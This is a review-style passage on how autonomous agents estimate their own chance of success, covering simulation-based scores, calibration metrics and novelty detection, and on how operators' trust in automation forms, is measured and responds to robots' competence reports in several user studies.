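The constant *k* sets how steeply the score changes near zero, and the examples here use *k* = 1. Suppose 80 of 100 simulated runs return +90 and 20 return −100. With a threshold of 0, the average gain is 0.8 × 90 = 72 and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The ratio of gain to shortfall is 3.6, and the score is (72 − 20)/(72 + 20), or about 0.57.

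| Simulated runs | Threshold | *U* | *L* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 return +90, 20 return −100 | 0 | 72 | 20 | 0.57 |
| 80 return +90, 20 return −100 | 50 | 32 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 99 return +20, 1 returns −550 | 0 | 19.8 | 5.5 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the agent and its results are the same, but with a stricter user the score falls almost to zero. The third row shows that very different sets of results can share a score, a weakness Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. One agent fails in a fifth of its runs, while the other fails in one run out of 100 but with a far worse loss. The intervention rule uses the probability and severity of failure separately, so an operator would learn more from seeing both than from seeing the score of 0.57.

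A low score can also have more than one cause. On one road network, the truck could not reach its goal without being caught, so even the best possible policy scored −1. On another, which had several escape routes, the truck scored −1 because its planner had stopped before finding a good policy. A dispatcher should cancel the first delivery but give the planner more computing time for the second.

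The solver-quality factor helps separate these cases by comparing the rewards the agent's policy earns in simulation with those a slower, trusted method would earn. The trusted method is too slow to run on every new task, so a neural network trained on 341 randomly generated road networks predicts its results. In an online study, supervisors who saw both scores completed more deliveries than those in the other groups.

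The method requires a way to simulate the task. Many RL agents learn a policy or value function without learning a model of the world, and Israelsen and colleagues say that full forecasts are much harder to obtain for them. One solution is to learn a simulator separately. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) does this with a neural network trained on recorded runs with random actions. The network takes a starting state and a policy and generates possible runs to the end of the task, without further observations. In one test, a simulated arm had to push a ball to a target. From 100 generated runs, the software could report "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The controller in these tests was a planner that used another learned model, but the simulator can accept any policy.

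An operator can compare a statement like this directly with an intervention threshold. The statement is also about the task itself, whereas a total reward of +90 is meaningful only to someone who knows how the designers defined the reward.

### Updating the estimate during the task

A forecast made before the trip cannot account for a spill halfway through. Simulating the whole task again at every time step would waste computing power, so Conlon and colleagues do it only after a surprising observation.

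Their delivery agent first simulates the task and stores, for each time step, the predicted distribution of each quantity it will monitor. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction and computes a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. A low index means the observation was surprising. If the index falls to 0.05 or lower, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current position and issues a new report.

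Suppose the agent predicts that its sensors will show no craters with probability 0.70, one with probability 0.20, two with probability 0.07 and three with probability 0.03. If it observes one crater, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, and the agent keeps its old forecast. If it observes two, the index is 0.03, and the agent simulates again. A needless simulation takes some computing time but disturbs the operator only if the new estimate differs, so the trigger can be far more sensitive than an alarm.

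Conlon and colleagues also tested whether the updated estimates moved in the right direction. In 100 runs they added obstacles to an empty course and later removed them, and in another 100 they did the reverse. The agent's confidence fell when the course became harder and rose when it became easier. Its sensors covered a radius of ten grid squares, so it could revise its estimate before it reached a new obstacle.

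The test conditions favored the agent. It monitored the number of craters and dust zones, which is what the researchers changed. Its simulator used the same rules of movement as the test environment and lacked only the new obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can respond when its map becomes outdated, but it does not test an agent whose model of its own movement is wrong. A robot with worn brakes could observe exactly the obstacles it expected and never trigger a new estimate.

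### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

When a robot estimates a 15% chance of dropping its load on a wet floor, the estimate can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. If the robot has crossed wet floors thousands of times, the estimate may mean that they are slippery and that it drops its load on about one trip in seven. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. If the robot has never crossed a wet floor, the 15% may be little more than a guess. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and can be reduced by further training. The distinction matters most when an operator is deciding whether to have the robot retrained.

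A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random samples of the data. Where there is plenty of data, the networks tend to make similar predictions. Where there is little, nothing forces them to agree. IxDRL's familiarity score is based on how far apart the predictions are:

$$F = 1 - \frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{M} d(\hat{s}_i,\,\hat{s}_j)$$

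Each of the *M* networks predicts the next state, and *d* is the distance between two predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the networks agree, the score is 1. Of the three agents in Sequeira and Gervasio's study, only Hopper had such an ensemble, and its score averaged close to 1. Hopper was in the environment where it trained, so a high score was expected and does not show how far the score would fall in a new one.

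Ensembles can also improve forecasts of a whole task. Acharya and colleagues' learned simulator covered only aleatoric uncertainty. A follow-up, *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), used an ensemble of such simulators to estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for an RL agent that learns a model of its world. It presented the two estimates alongside the forecast and described these methods as preliminary.

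A novelty detector measures how much the present input differs from earlier inputs. BAE Systems' MindfuL software, for example, compares sensor data with a memory of past conditions. But novelty is an imperfect sign of danger. If the warehouse owner repaints the walls, the camera images will look new although the robot drives as well as before. The detector can also miss a real danger, such as a ramp that the robot has fallen down 1,000 times, because the ramp is familiar. As with the wet-floor alarm, the operator still needs to know how often the agent fails after a novelty warning.

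### Comparing estimates with outcomes

Researchers test an agent's estimates by recording its predicted probability of success before each run and whether the run succeeded. They group the runs by predicted probability and plot each group's success rate against that probability to make a calibration curve. If the estimates are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

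$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

A third test measures how well the estimates rank successful runs above failed ones. It pairs every successful run with every failed run and calculates how often the successful run had the higher estimate, counting ties as half. The result, called the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

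The delivery robot that failed on 2 of 980 clear runs and 8 of 20 foggy ones shows why a single test is not enough:

| Stated chance of success | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on every run | Yes | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 99.8% in clear weather, 60% in fog | Yes | 0.0068 | 0.89 |
| 90% in clear weather, 10% in fog | No | 0.0212 | 0.89 |

The first estimate passes the calibration test but is useless for deciding which runs to supervise. The third is far too pessimistic and has the worst Brier score, yet an operator could use it to pick out the foggy runs. When failures are rare, the Brier score mostly reflects the many easy runs, so an operator who wants to know when to step in should first check how well an estimate ranks runs by risk of failure. The probabilities themselves matter once the operator compares them with a threshold.

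Acharya and colleagues measured Brier scores for their learned simulator on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and pushing the ball to a target. They compared it with two simpler simulators over 1,000 forecasts:

| Simulator | Pole | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Models randomness and remembers earlier states | 0.145 | 0.088 |
| Models randomness but has no memory | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| Has memory but always predicts a single outcome | 0.312 | 0.162 |

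The full simulator was also the closest to calibrated on the ball task, though not perfectly. The single-outcome simulator could only predict certain success or certain failure, and when the researchers added random noise to the pole task, it scored 0.485, much worse than always saying 50%. Whether 0.145 is a good score depends on how often the pole stayed up. If it stayed up 80% of the time, a forecaster who always said 80% would score 0.16 without knowing anything about individual runs.

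A larger and more recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested agents based on language models, which use software tools instead of controlling machines. It covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks involved web research and handling files, and the other involved customer service for an airline. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. They were also generally better at giving successes higher confidence than failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Better calibration therefore does not guarantee that an agent can pick out its own failures. The agents also gave these ratings after finishing the work, which would be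 too late for a person supervising a moving vehicle.

Errors in the test can also make an agent look poorly calibrated. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and says so looks overconfident. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly better calibration on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

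### How self-assessments fail

A simulator can share the errors of the agent it assesses. Suppose every floor is dry in the warehouse robot's model of the world. The robot simulates 100,000 trips, drops the load in about 260 of them, and reports a 0.26% risk. On a wet floor the true risk is 15%, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind their scores come mostly from the agent's own model of the task and may be untrustworthy. Their framework offers some protection, because a low score for model validity is a reason to doubt the forecast, but they have no finished formula for that score. The statistical checks they propose compare the model with records of real runs, which a robot on its first trip does not have. For a first trip, they suggest using formal methods to check in advance that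 the model has the properties needed for safe planning, but a model that wrongly treats every floor as dry could still pass.

A simulator with low prediction error can still be wrong about the effects of a policy's actions. The first models of the cooling plants predicted energy use accurately, but their predictions did not distinguish one action from another. To forecast how a policy will perform, a simulator must respond correctly to the policy's actions, including those that are rare in the training data.

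Scores based on the value function inherit any flaw in the reward. If the designers reward a robot for speed and forget to penalize broken goods, its estimated value can stay high while it keeps breaking them. Goal conduciveness will look normal, and so will incongruity, because the rewards arrive as predicted. The doughnut truck shows a milder version of this fault. It loses reward for every step before it reaches its goal, including steps spent evading the gang. Israelsen and colleagues note that an outcome score based on total reward therefore measures how well the truck reaches its goal quickly, but not how well it avoids capture.

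Designers can avoid this by defining the outcome separately from the reward. In an extended version of the formula, the user ranks outcome categories, such as "cargo lost", "late" and "on time", and chooses the lowest acceptable one. The estimate then refers to something the user cares about, regardless of what the agent learned to maximize.

Distribution shift, where conditions differ from the training data, is the hardest problem because the competence estimate usually comes from learned networks too. A network trained without data from icy roads will still output a risk estimate on ice, and that estimate may be too low. Acharya and colleagues did not test this case. In one of their tests, the strength of the simulated arm varied and the simulator received no direct information about it, but the training data included the same variation. They left conditions outside the training data to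 future work. Ensembles help when their members disagree about a new situation, but networks with the same design and similar training data can all give the same wrong answer.

Scaling a score can hide a drop in performance. IxDRL's value score assigns −1 to the lowest value in the recorded runs and 1 to the highest. If a developer records new runs in a building where the robot does badly everywhere, the least bad moment will still score 1. A live display would need to keep the scale from the original runs so that operators could compare values in the new building with those in the old one.

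Some dangers will escape all of these methods because, as Israelsen and colleagues put it, an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

### Self-assessment and outside testing

Alternatively, someone else can run the agent many times and count its failures. Such a test measures real outcomes, so it does not depend on the agent's model or reward. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a single run of each task is not enough, and recommend repeating every task, varying the conditions, and testing again at intervals as the surroundings change.

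Repetition reveals something that an overall success rate hides. Imagine two robots that each succeed on 60% of their trips over ten routes. The first always succeeds on six routes and always fails on the other four. The second has a 60% chance on every route. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, where *pₜ* is the success rate on task *t* and *T* is the number of tasks:

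$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

The first robot scores 1 and the second scores 0.04. An operator can keep the first robot off four routes. Knowing the route does not help with the second, and a self-assessment can help only if its good and bad trips differ in some other way that the robot can detect in time. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found low consistency across all the models, although they had turned off the main source of randomness where possible.

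Outside tests require many trials when failures are rare, and they cover only the conditions the testers thought to include. They also produce averages. A test can show that the robot drops 15% of its loads on wet floors, but something still has to detect that the floor is wet today. Self-assessment is useful for this because it applies to the current situation.

The two work best together, with the agent sorting situations by risk and the testers measuring the failure rate in each group. Suppose the warehouse robot labels each trip low, medium or high risk. Testers run 200 trips with each label and count 1, 4 and 30 dropped loads. The operator's display can then show failure rates of 0.5%, 2% and 15%. With a threshold of 3%, the operator takes over only on high-risk trips. The agent's risk estimates don't have to be calibrated, but they do have to rank the trips correctly. If the agent labeled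 a trip with a new hazard as low risk, the operator still wouldn't take over.

After retraining, the new policy can produce new labels immediately, but the failure rates displayed with them were measured with the old policy. Those rates remain out of date until the testers have repeated enough of their 600 trips with the new policy.

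## How operators' trust forms and how it is measured

A displayed failure rate helps only if the operator acts on it, and people rarely calculate before each decision. More often they act on trust, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its operator to understand fully and when procedures do not cover the situation, both of which are often true of learned policies. However, much of the research they review used conventional automation, such as the pump controller in a simulated pasteurization plant, so its findings may not all apply to learned policies.

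### What trust rests on

Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For a car that steers itself on motorways, performance is what the car does, such as how well it has kept its lane on past trips. Process is how it works. A driver who knows that the car uses a camera to follow lane markings can expect trouble when snow covers them. Purpose is what the designers built the car for, which does not include city streets.

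Operators can trust a system before they have seen it perform. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read what an automatic controller was for trusted it highly from the start and judged its dependability and predictability only later. A learned policy's network does not show the reasons for its choices, so trust in the policy has to rest mostly on its record and stated purpose. That trust may be fragile, since Lee and See report that trust is more stable when it has several grounds than when it has only one.

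People may also use shortcuts, trusting a machine because of its reputation, its resemblance to other machines they know or how it makes them feel. False alarms usually slow people's responses to warnings, but in one study, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. In another study, more realistic images made people rely more on a system that pointed out possible targets.

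### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Suppose the car completes 98% of its motorway trips without help in clear weather, 90% in rain and 60% in snow. Calibration is how well the driver's trust matches these figures. A driver who expects the car to complete 95% of snowy trips overtrusts it, and one who expects 30% distrusts it.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the driver expects success rates of 85% in clear weather, 83% in rain and 80% in snow, resolution is poor, because trust falls by only 5 percentage points while the car's capability falls by 38. The driver's expectations, like the delivery robot's reports of a 99% chance of success before every run, don't show which trips to watch.

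Specificity is how much trust differs between functions and changes from moment to moment. If a car brakes smoothly but drifts on bends, the driver should trust its braking more than its steering. When low sun dazzles the camera, trust should fall at once, then return when the car enters shade. Operators can make some of these distinctions. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

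A rise in average trust doesn't show that calibration has improved. Suppose the correct expectation is 98% in clear weather and 60% in snow, and an advertisement raises a driver's expectation from 80% to 95% in clear weather and from 60% to 95% in snow. Average trust rises from 70% to 95%. The error shrinks from 18 points to 3 in clear weather but grows from 0 to 35 in snow, so the average error rises from 9 points to 19. Averaging over people can also hide errors. If half of all drivers expect 30% in snow and the other half expect 90%, their average is correct, but each driver is off by 30 points. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

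### Trust and reliance can differ

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is the act of leaving control with the agent. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when its automated navigation failed. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers.

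Parasuraman and Riley report that false alarms commonly cause disuse. But ignoring an alarm can cost less than responding to it, as it did for the less reliable warehouse alarm, so an observer cannot identify disuse without knowing the costs of both choices.

Trust and reliance generally rise together, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that the strength of the link varies widely. A driver who trusts an automated car may still take the wheel out of curiosity about how it handles, or because they think they drive even better. A driver who distrusts the automation may leave it on because they are busy, or because a bend is too close for a safe takeover. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes how a harder task can lead people to depend more on automation, because they find the task difficult, but trust it less, because they see its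 mistakes.

Self-confidence accounts for part of the difference. Lee and See report that operators tend to choose manual control when they trust themselves more than the automation. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more when drivers were in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. This confidence can be misplaced, as in another experiment where people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed just as well as they did.

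Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found that participants' trust in an automated aid did not match their use of it. The aid helped them identify colors, and its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The groups' trust did not differ at any stage, but their use of the aid followed its reliability. Trust ratings alone would not have shown that participants were adapting.

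### Four ways to measure trust

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 measures. They include questionnaires, the share of the task that people give to the agent, how often people intervene, and where they look. Each can give a misleading reading:

| Measure | Usual sign of high trust | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The operator reports high trust | Faulty memory, or a scale that draws positive answers |
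| Share of control | The agent does most of the task | Heavy workload, or an operator who lacks confidence |
| Intervention rate | The operator rarely steps in | An agent that rarely fails, or an operator who is not watching |
| Gaze | The operator seldom looks at the agent's work | Another task that needs the operator's eyes |

Questionnaires measure the attitude most directly, but researchers must either interrupt the task to use them or rely on people's memories afterwards. Kohn and colleagues found that researchers used their own scales more often than any published one, which makes results hard to compare. Even established questionnaires may measure more than the attitude. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) notes that many ask both what people think of a system and whether they intend to use it.

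Researchers can record behavior without interrupting anyone. In the crater-grid experiment by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, for instance, the share of control was part of the task. However, many attitudes can lead to the same behavior.

An intervention rate also doesn't measure whether the operator chose the right moments. Imagine two warehouse operators who each take over on 50 trips out of 1,000, so both have an intervention rate of 5%. One takes over on the 50 wet trips, at an average cost of $0.40 per trip. The other picks 50 trips at random, at an average cost of $1.10 per trip, which is worse than never intervening.

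Studies have found that people who trust automation more monitor it less, and eye trackers record changes in attention within milliseconds. However, a bored operator may check a robot they trust completely, and gaze data show where a driver looked but not whether they noticed a cyclist. Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioral measures with a questionnaire, which helps separate the effects of trust from those of workload.

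### How experience changes trust

Operators' trust in a robot affects how much of its performance they see. Those who leave it in control watch it succeed, trust it more and may then watch it less closely and miss occasional faults. Those who take over never find out what the robot would have done. Lee and See suggest that this feedback can turn a small difference in initial trust into a large difference in use, with one operator leaving nearly everything to the automation and another doing nearly everything by hand.

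Early failures do lasting damage to trust. When automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people still trust it less and use it less. Trust holds up better when automation starts out reliable and then gets worse. Promising too much can also lead people to expect perfection, and they may then abandon a useful system after its first mistake.

Failures affect operators' trust more than successes do, and Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behavior tends to determine how much people trust it. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because a rare event can be much stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose an operator thinks a new robot is equally likely to be a good one that drops 1% of its loads or a bad one that drops 10%. After one successful trip, the probability that the robot is bad falls only from 50% to about 48%. If the robot instead drops its first load, that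 probability rises to about 91%.

Operators' trust can depend more on whether a fault is predictable than on how large it is. In simulated plants, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large but constant error, for which operators could compensate. If the same is true of learned policies, failures that nobody can anticipate will reduce trust more than you would expect from their number alone.

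After a temporary fault, trust recovers gradually. In Lee and Moray's experiments, which Lee and See summarize, the fault's effect on trust faded exponentially. If a dropped load lowered trust by 20 points and the effect shrank by a tenth on each later trip, trust would still be about 10 points lower after seven trips. A model of this kind explained 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. With a permanent fault, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust may not fully recover even when reliability does, perhaps because operators who have switched to manual control cannot see the improvement.

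### A model of trust in a search swarm

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which trust can fall and rise at different speeds. The model estimates an operator's trust from the robots' recent performance, so the operator does not have to keep answering questions. To fit it, the researchers had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching a 50-kilometer square for 30 survivors. The robots moved in a ring along a set path and did not use a learned policy.

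Participants chose the size of the ring. A wide ring covered ground faster, but a narrow one was better for confirming survivors. They also solved subtraction problems for points. Whenever their trust changed, they adjusted their reported trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had made no report for 45 seconds. Each person did a short practice and two full sessions. The researchers fitted the model to the first full session and tested it on the second.

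The model's measure of performance, *P*, compares the recent rate of finding survivors with a longer-term rate that stands for the operator's expectations. Except near the ends of the scale, it updates trust, *T*, as follows:

$$T_{k+1} = \begin{cases} A_{-}T_k + B_{-}P_k + G_{-} & \text{if } P_k < 0\\ A_{+}T_k + B_{+}P_k + G_{+} & \text{if } P_k \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

*A* sets how much trust carries over from one time step to the next, *B* sets how strongly performance affects trust, and *G* is a constant. Separate values for poor and good performance let the model represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

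Williams and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their values of *A*. In the "ambivalent" group (59%), trust carried over at about the same rate in good and bad periods, but performance affected trust nearly three times as strongly when it was poor. The "pessimistic" group (33%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. Their *A* was 0.988 in bad periods and 0.997 in good ones, which means trust covers half the distance to its new level in about 60 time steps when performance is poor and about 230 when it is good. The "optimistic" group (8%) lost trust slowly and regained it quickly. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, or 49 of the 51 participants.

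In the second session, each group's model had a smaller maximum prediction error than a single model for everyone. The pessimistic and optimistic group models also had smaller maximum errors than models fitted to each person separately, which Williams and colleagues attribute to the personal models fitting the quirks of one session too closely. These smaller maximum errors are weaker evidence for the group models than they seem, because the largest error among 4 or 16 people tends to be smaller than the largest among all participants, even if the model is no better.

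Assigning a new operator to a group could take less data than fitting a personal model, but the groups need testing with more people. In the pessimistic group, *B* is negative, so the model predicts slightly lower trust when the robots do better within a good or a bad period. This suggests that the model captured the gradual drift in these people's trust better than their response to performance. The model also doesn't account for events outside the search, so if an operator hears that the same robots failed elsewhere, their trust may drop while the estimate stays the same. The model includes an equation for predicting interventions from trust, but the published tests cover only its trust predictions.

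### Comparing trust with trustworthiness

To detect overtrust, a system needs estimates of both the agent's competence and the operator's trust. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a test system that computes both and responds when they differ. The agent was a chatbot based on an OpenAI language model, and the tasks concerned hiring, finance and law, so the study did not test how people supervise moving machines. It recorded 144 steps from 15 participants.

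A researcher whose role was hidden from participants sometimes introduced flaws into the chatbot's answers and recorded how serious each one was. These records lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score, which ran from 0 to 1. A separate score on the same scale measured each participant's trust. About 85% of its weight came from whether the participant accepted or rejected an answer, and the rest came from their ratings. If the two scores differed by more than a set amount, the system displayed a warning, and the researcher could also have the chatbot correct or explain its answer.

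The researcher degraded the chatbot 25 times. The participant's trust score did not change on 16 of those occasions, and on the other nine it sometimes fell and sometimes rose. The standard warning to check the answer had little effect by itself. The trust score stayed the same on 21 of the 26 occasions when an apparently overtrusting participant received it.

The results do not show why trust stayed the same. Participants may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and thought them unimportant. The results also do not show what effect the warnings, corrections or explanations had, because the researcher chose when to step in rather than doing so at random. Of the 21 corrections and explanations, 8 came within two steps of a fall in the participant's trust, so any later recovery might have happened anyway. Participants could also see their scores throughout, which may have influenced their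 ratings.

Some of the apparent miscalibration came from the scoring, which compared two measures that were not comparable even though both used a scale from 0 to 1. Every machine score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' scores started at an average of 0.658, based on a questionnaire. The system therefore classified all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it.

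### Calibrated trust or appropriate reliance

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as the ideal, with neither misuse nor disuse. But calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it covers only the agent's chance of failure and not the other factors that set the threshold for taking over. An operator can also make good decisions without knowing how often the agent fails, by following a sound instruction. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023) notes that people's trust in automation may not predict how well they detect its failures.

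Reliance is the better final test of whether competency information has helped, because the consequences depend on what operators do. The test is slow when failures are rare, since an operator who is ready to step in and one who has stopped watching may behave identically until something goes wrong. Even a missed failure does not prove overtrust. Lee and See cite an argument by the psychologist Neville Moray that ideal monitoring balances the burden of looking against the chance of a failure, so even an ideal operator will miss some failures.

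Measuring trust can reveal an operator's mistaken belief before it leads to a bad decision, if the questions are specific enough. Researchers can ask how often the operator expects the robot to succeed on a wet floor and on a dry one, then compare the answers with test results. One questionnaire that Kohn and colleagues review comes close to this by asking people to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will meet various criteria.

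## Experiments that tell supervisors what a robot can do

A robot could correct an operator's mistaken expectations by reporting its chances of success before it sets off, provided the report is accurate and the operator acts on it. Conlon and colleagues examined both requirements in their crater-grid experiment, giving some participants a report based on simulations of the task and others a report picked at random.

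### Accurate and random reports in a crater field

The researchers recruited 155 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Participants guided a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 8 high. The map showed the goal and the area the robot's sensors had covered so far, and the rest was dark. Obstacles only blocked the way. Debris could throw the robot into a neighboring square, but only while the robot was driving itself. Entering a crater ended the task at once, whether the robot or the participant was driving.

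Each task was worth 5 points towards a cash bonus. Participants lost 0.1 points for every move they made by hand, 3 for aborting, and all 5 if the robot fell into a crater. Driving a ten-square stretch by hand therefore lost them 1 point. When the rest of the route was safe, a participant who could drive that stretch without an accident was better off taking over if the robot had more than a 20% chance of failing on it. Aborting at the start kept 2 points, so it was better than leaving the robot alone for the whole trip only if the robot's chance of failing was above 60%.

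All participants completed some tasks with a report of the robot's confidence and some without. The report was a sentence such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with five possible labels from "very bad" to "very good". In the informed group, the label came from 100 simulated trips over the same course. In the random group, each label was equally likely, regardless of the course.

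The researchers also varied how the robots drove. Some robots always followed a route computed in advance, and others chose a random direction half the time. A random choice among four directions matches the planned move a quarter of the time, so these robots departed from their plan on about three moves in eight. None of the robots used a policy learned by RL, and participants did not know which kind of robot or report they had.

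Participants failed significantly fewer tasks with informed reports than with no report. Conlon and colleagues describe the effect as moderate and give its size as 0.22 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1. The statistics printed beside it give a smaller figure. For two conditions and three outcomes (success, failure and abort), the formula is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{19.813}{904}} \approx 0.15$$

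By the usual rule of thumb, 0.15 is a small effect. The 904 in the formula is the number of tasks, and each person contributed several. A cautious person's results tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 904 independent observations.

It is also unclear how much the accuracy of the reports contributed. The test compared informed reports with no reports and left out the random ones, so perhaps any message about the robot's confidence would have made people more careful. Aborts rose when a report was present, and an aborted task cannot end in a crater. Some of those aborts were probably good decisions, since giving up a hopeless trip saves 2 points, but others may have ended trips that the robot would have completed. A count of failures does not distinguish between the two.

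The clearest result concerns who drove. Conlon and colleagues measured this with the control proportion:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

Here *a* is the number of moves each made. If the robot makes 24 moves and the participant makes 6, the result is 0.6. Participants did more of the driving when the label was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good", although they still left some driving to the robot on tasks with poor labels. The designers wanted this pattern in the informed group.

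However, participants also tended to follow inaccurate reports. When the reports were random, they took over on courses the robot could have crossed if they saw "very bad" and left it to drive among craters if they saw "very good". They had little opportunity to learn that the reports were inaccurate, because they completed only about four tasks with reports and even an accurate forecast is sometimes followed by a failure. Still, a robot with poor self-assessment can make supervision worse than a robot that displays no reports.

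Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. As Conlon and colleagues describe the method, the 100 simulations assumed that the robot would follow its plan. A robot that moved at random half the time drove much worse than the simulated one, so its report reflected the difficulty of the course but overstated the robot's ability.

### What happened to trust

Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher with informed reports than without, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25). The paper's abstract mentions small increases in trust but omits that they were not significant. The robot's behavior affected trust far more than its reports did, with ratings about one standard deviation higher for robots that followed their plan than for those that often moved at random.

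Participants filled in the trust questionnaire once per set of four tasks, for a total of roughly 310 questionnaires, yet the test comparing good and bad drivers has more than 1,000 degrees of freedom. The researchers seem to have counted each questionnaire four times, once for every task in its set. Counting this way makes a statistically significant result easier to reach, but the gain from the reports was still not significant.

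Average trust could stay flat even if the reports worked, because accurate reports should raise trust before easy courses and lower it before hard ones, and the two changes could cancel out. A questionnaire completed after a mixed set of courses cannot detect this. Conlon and colleagues also suggest that people asked about the robot's performance may have thought only of its driving, not its skill at judging itself.

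The abstract of a second paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), lists "increased trust" among the benefits of self-assessment reports. This is not an independent finding, since Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers as products of the same 155-person study.

### Approving or cancelling a delivery

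Brett Israelsen ran an earlier online study, also on Mechanical Turk, with 255 people acting as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. Israelsen and colleagues summarize it in their account of machine self-confidence. Each dispatcher saw a road map showing the truck, its destination and the motorcycle gang, then authorized or cancelled the delivery. Some also saw a rating of the likely outcome, a rating of the truck's planner, or both, while a control group saw neither. The planner used tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and chooses the most promising, so it was not a policy learned by RL either.

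Dispatchers earned money for successful deliveries. They paid a heavy penalty if they approved a trip that ended in capture and a light one if they cancelled. Those who saw both ratings completed more deliveries on average than the other groups, and they reported slightly more trust in the truck.

This is better evidence of improved decisions than a fall in failures alone, because a dispatcher could not complete more deliveries by cancelling everything. But the study tested only the decision to delegate, since the dispatcher had nothing to do once the truck had left. It also had no group that received random ratings, so it does not show whether dispatchers would have noticed worthless ratings.

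Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign. The task was hard and the truck often failed, so a large rise would have suggested that people trusted the truck more just because they saw a rating. That is reasonable, but the average would also change little if the ratings hardly affected trust. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have to compare each dispatcher's expectations with the truck's success rate on easy and hard maps.

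The researchers generated 500 road networks and dropped 159, either because they had so many roads that people would struggle to read them or because the truck started too near the gang or the destination. Dispatchers could therefore judge the remaining maps partly by eye. A rating might be more useful on a tangled map, where a person can't see the danger, but people would also be less able to notice when the rating was wrong.

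Luck makes it harder for dispatchers to learn from each delivery. When the researchers plotted single deliveries against the two ratings, successes were more common where both ratings were high, but some deliveries succeeded where both were low. A dispatcher who approves a trip with low ratings and sees the truck arrive safely might conclude that the ratings were wrong, even though a few such trips are bound to succeed.

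### Reports that change during the task

A label shown at the start becomes outdated if something blocks the road. The human evidence in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) consists of ten demonstration runs in which the first author played the supervisor. These runs show that the system works on a real robot, but not whether an ordinary operator would benefit. In their review of the evidence, however, Israelsen and colleagues cite the paper as a further participant study with similar findings, on real hardware "with observable physical consequences".

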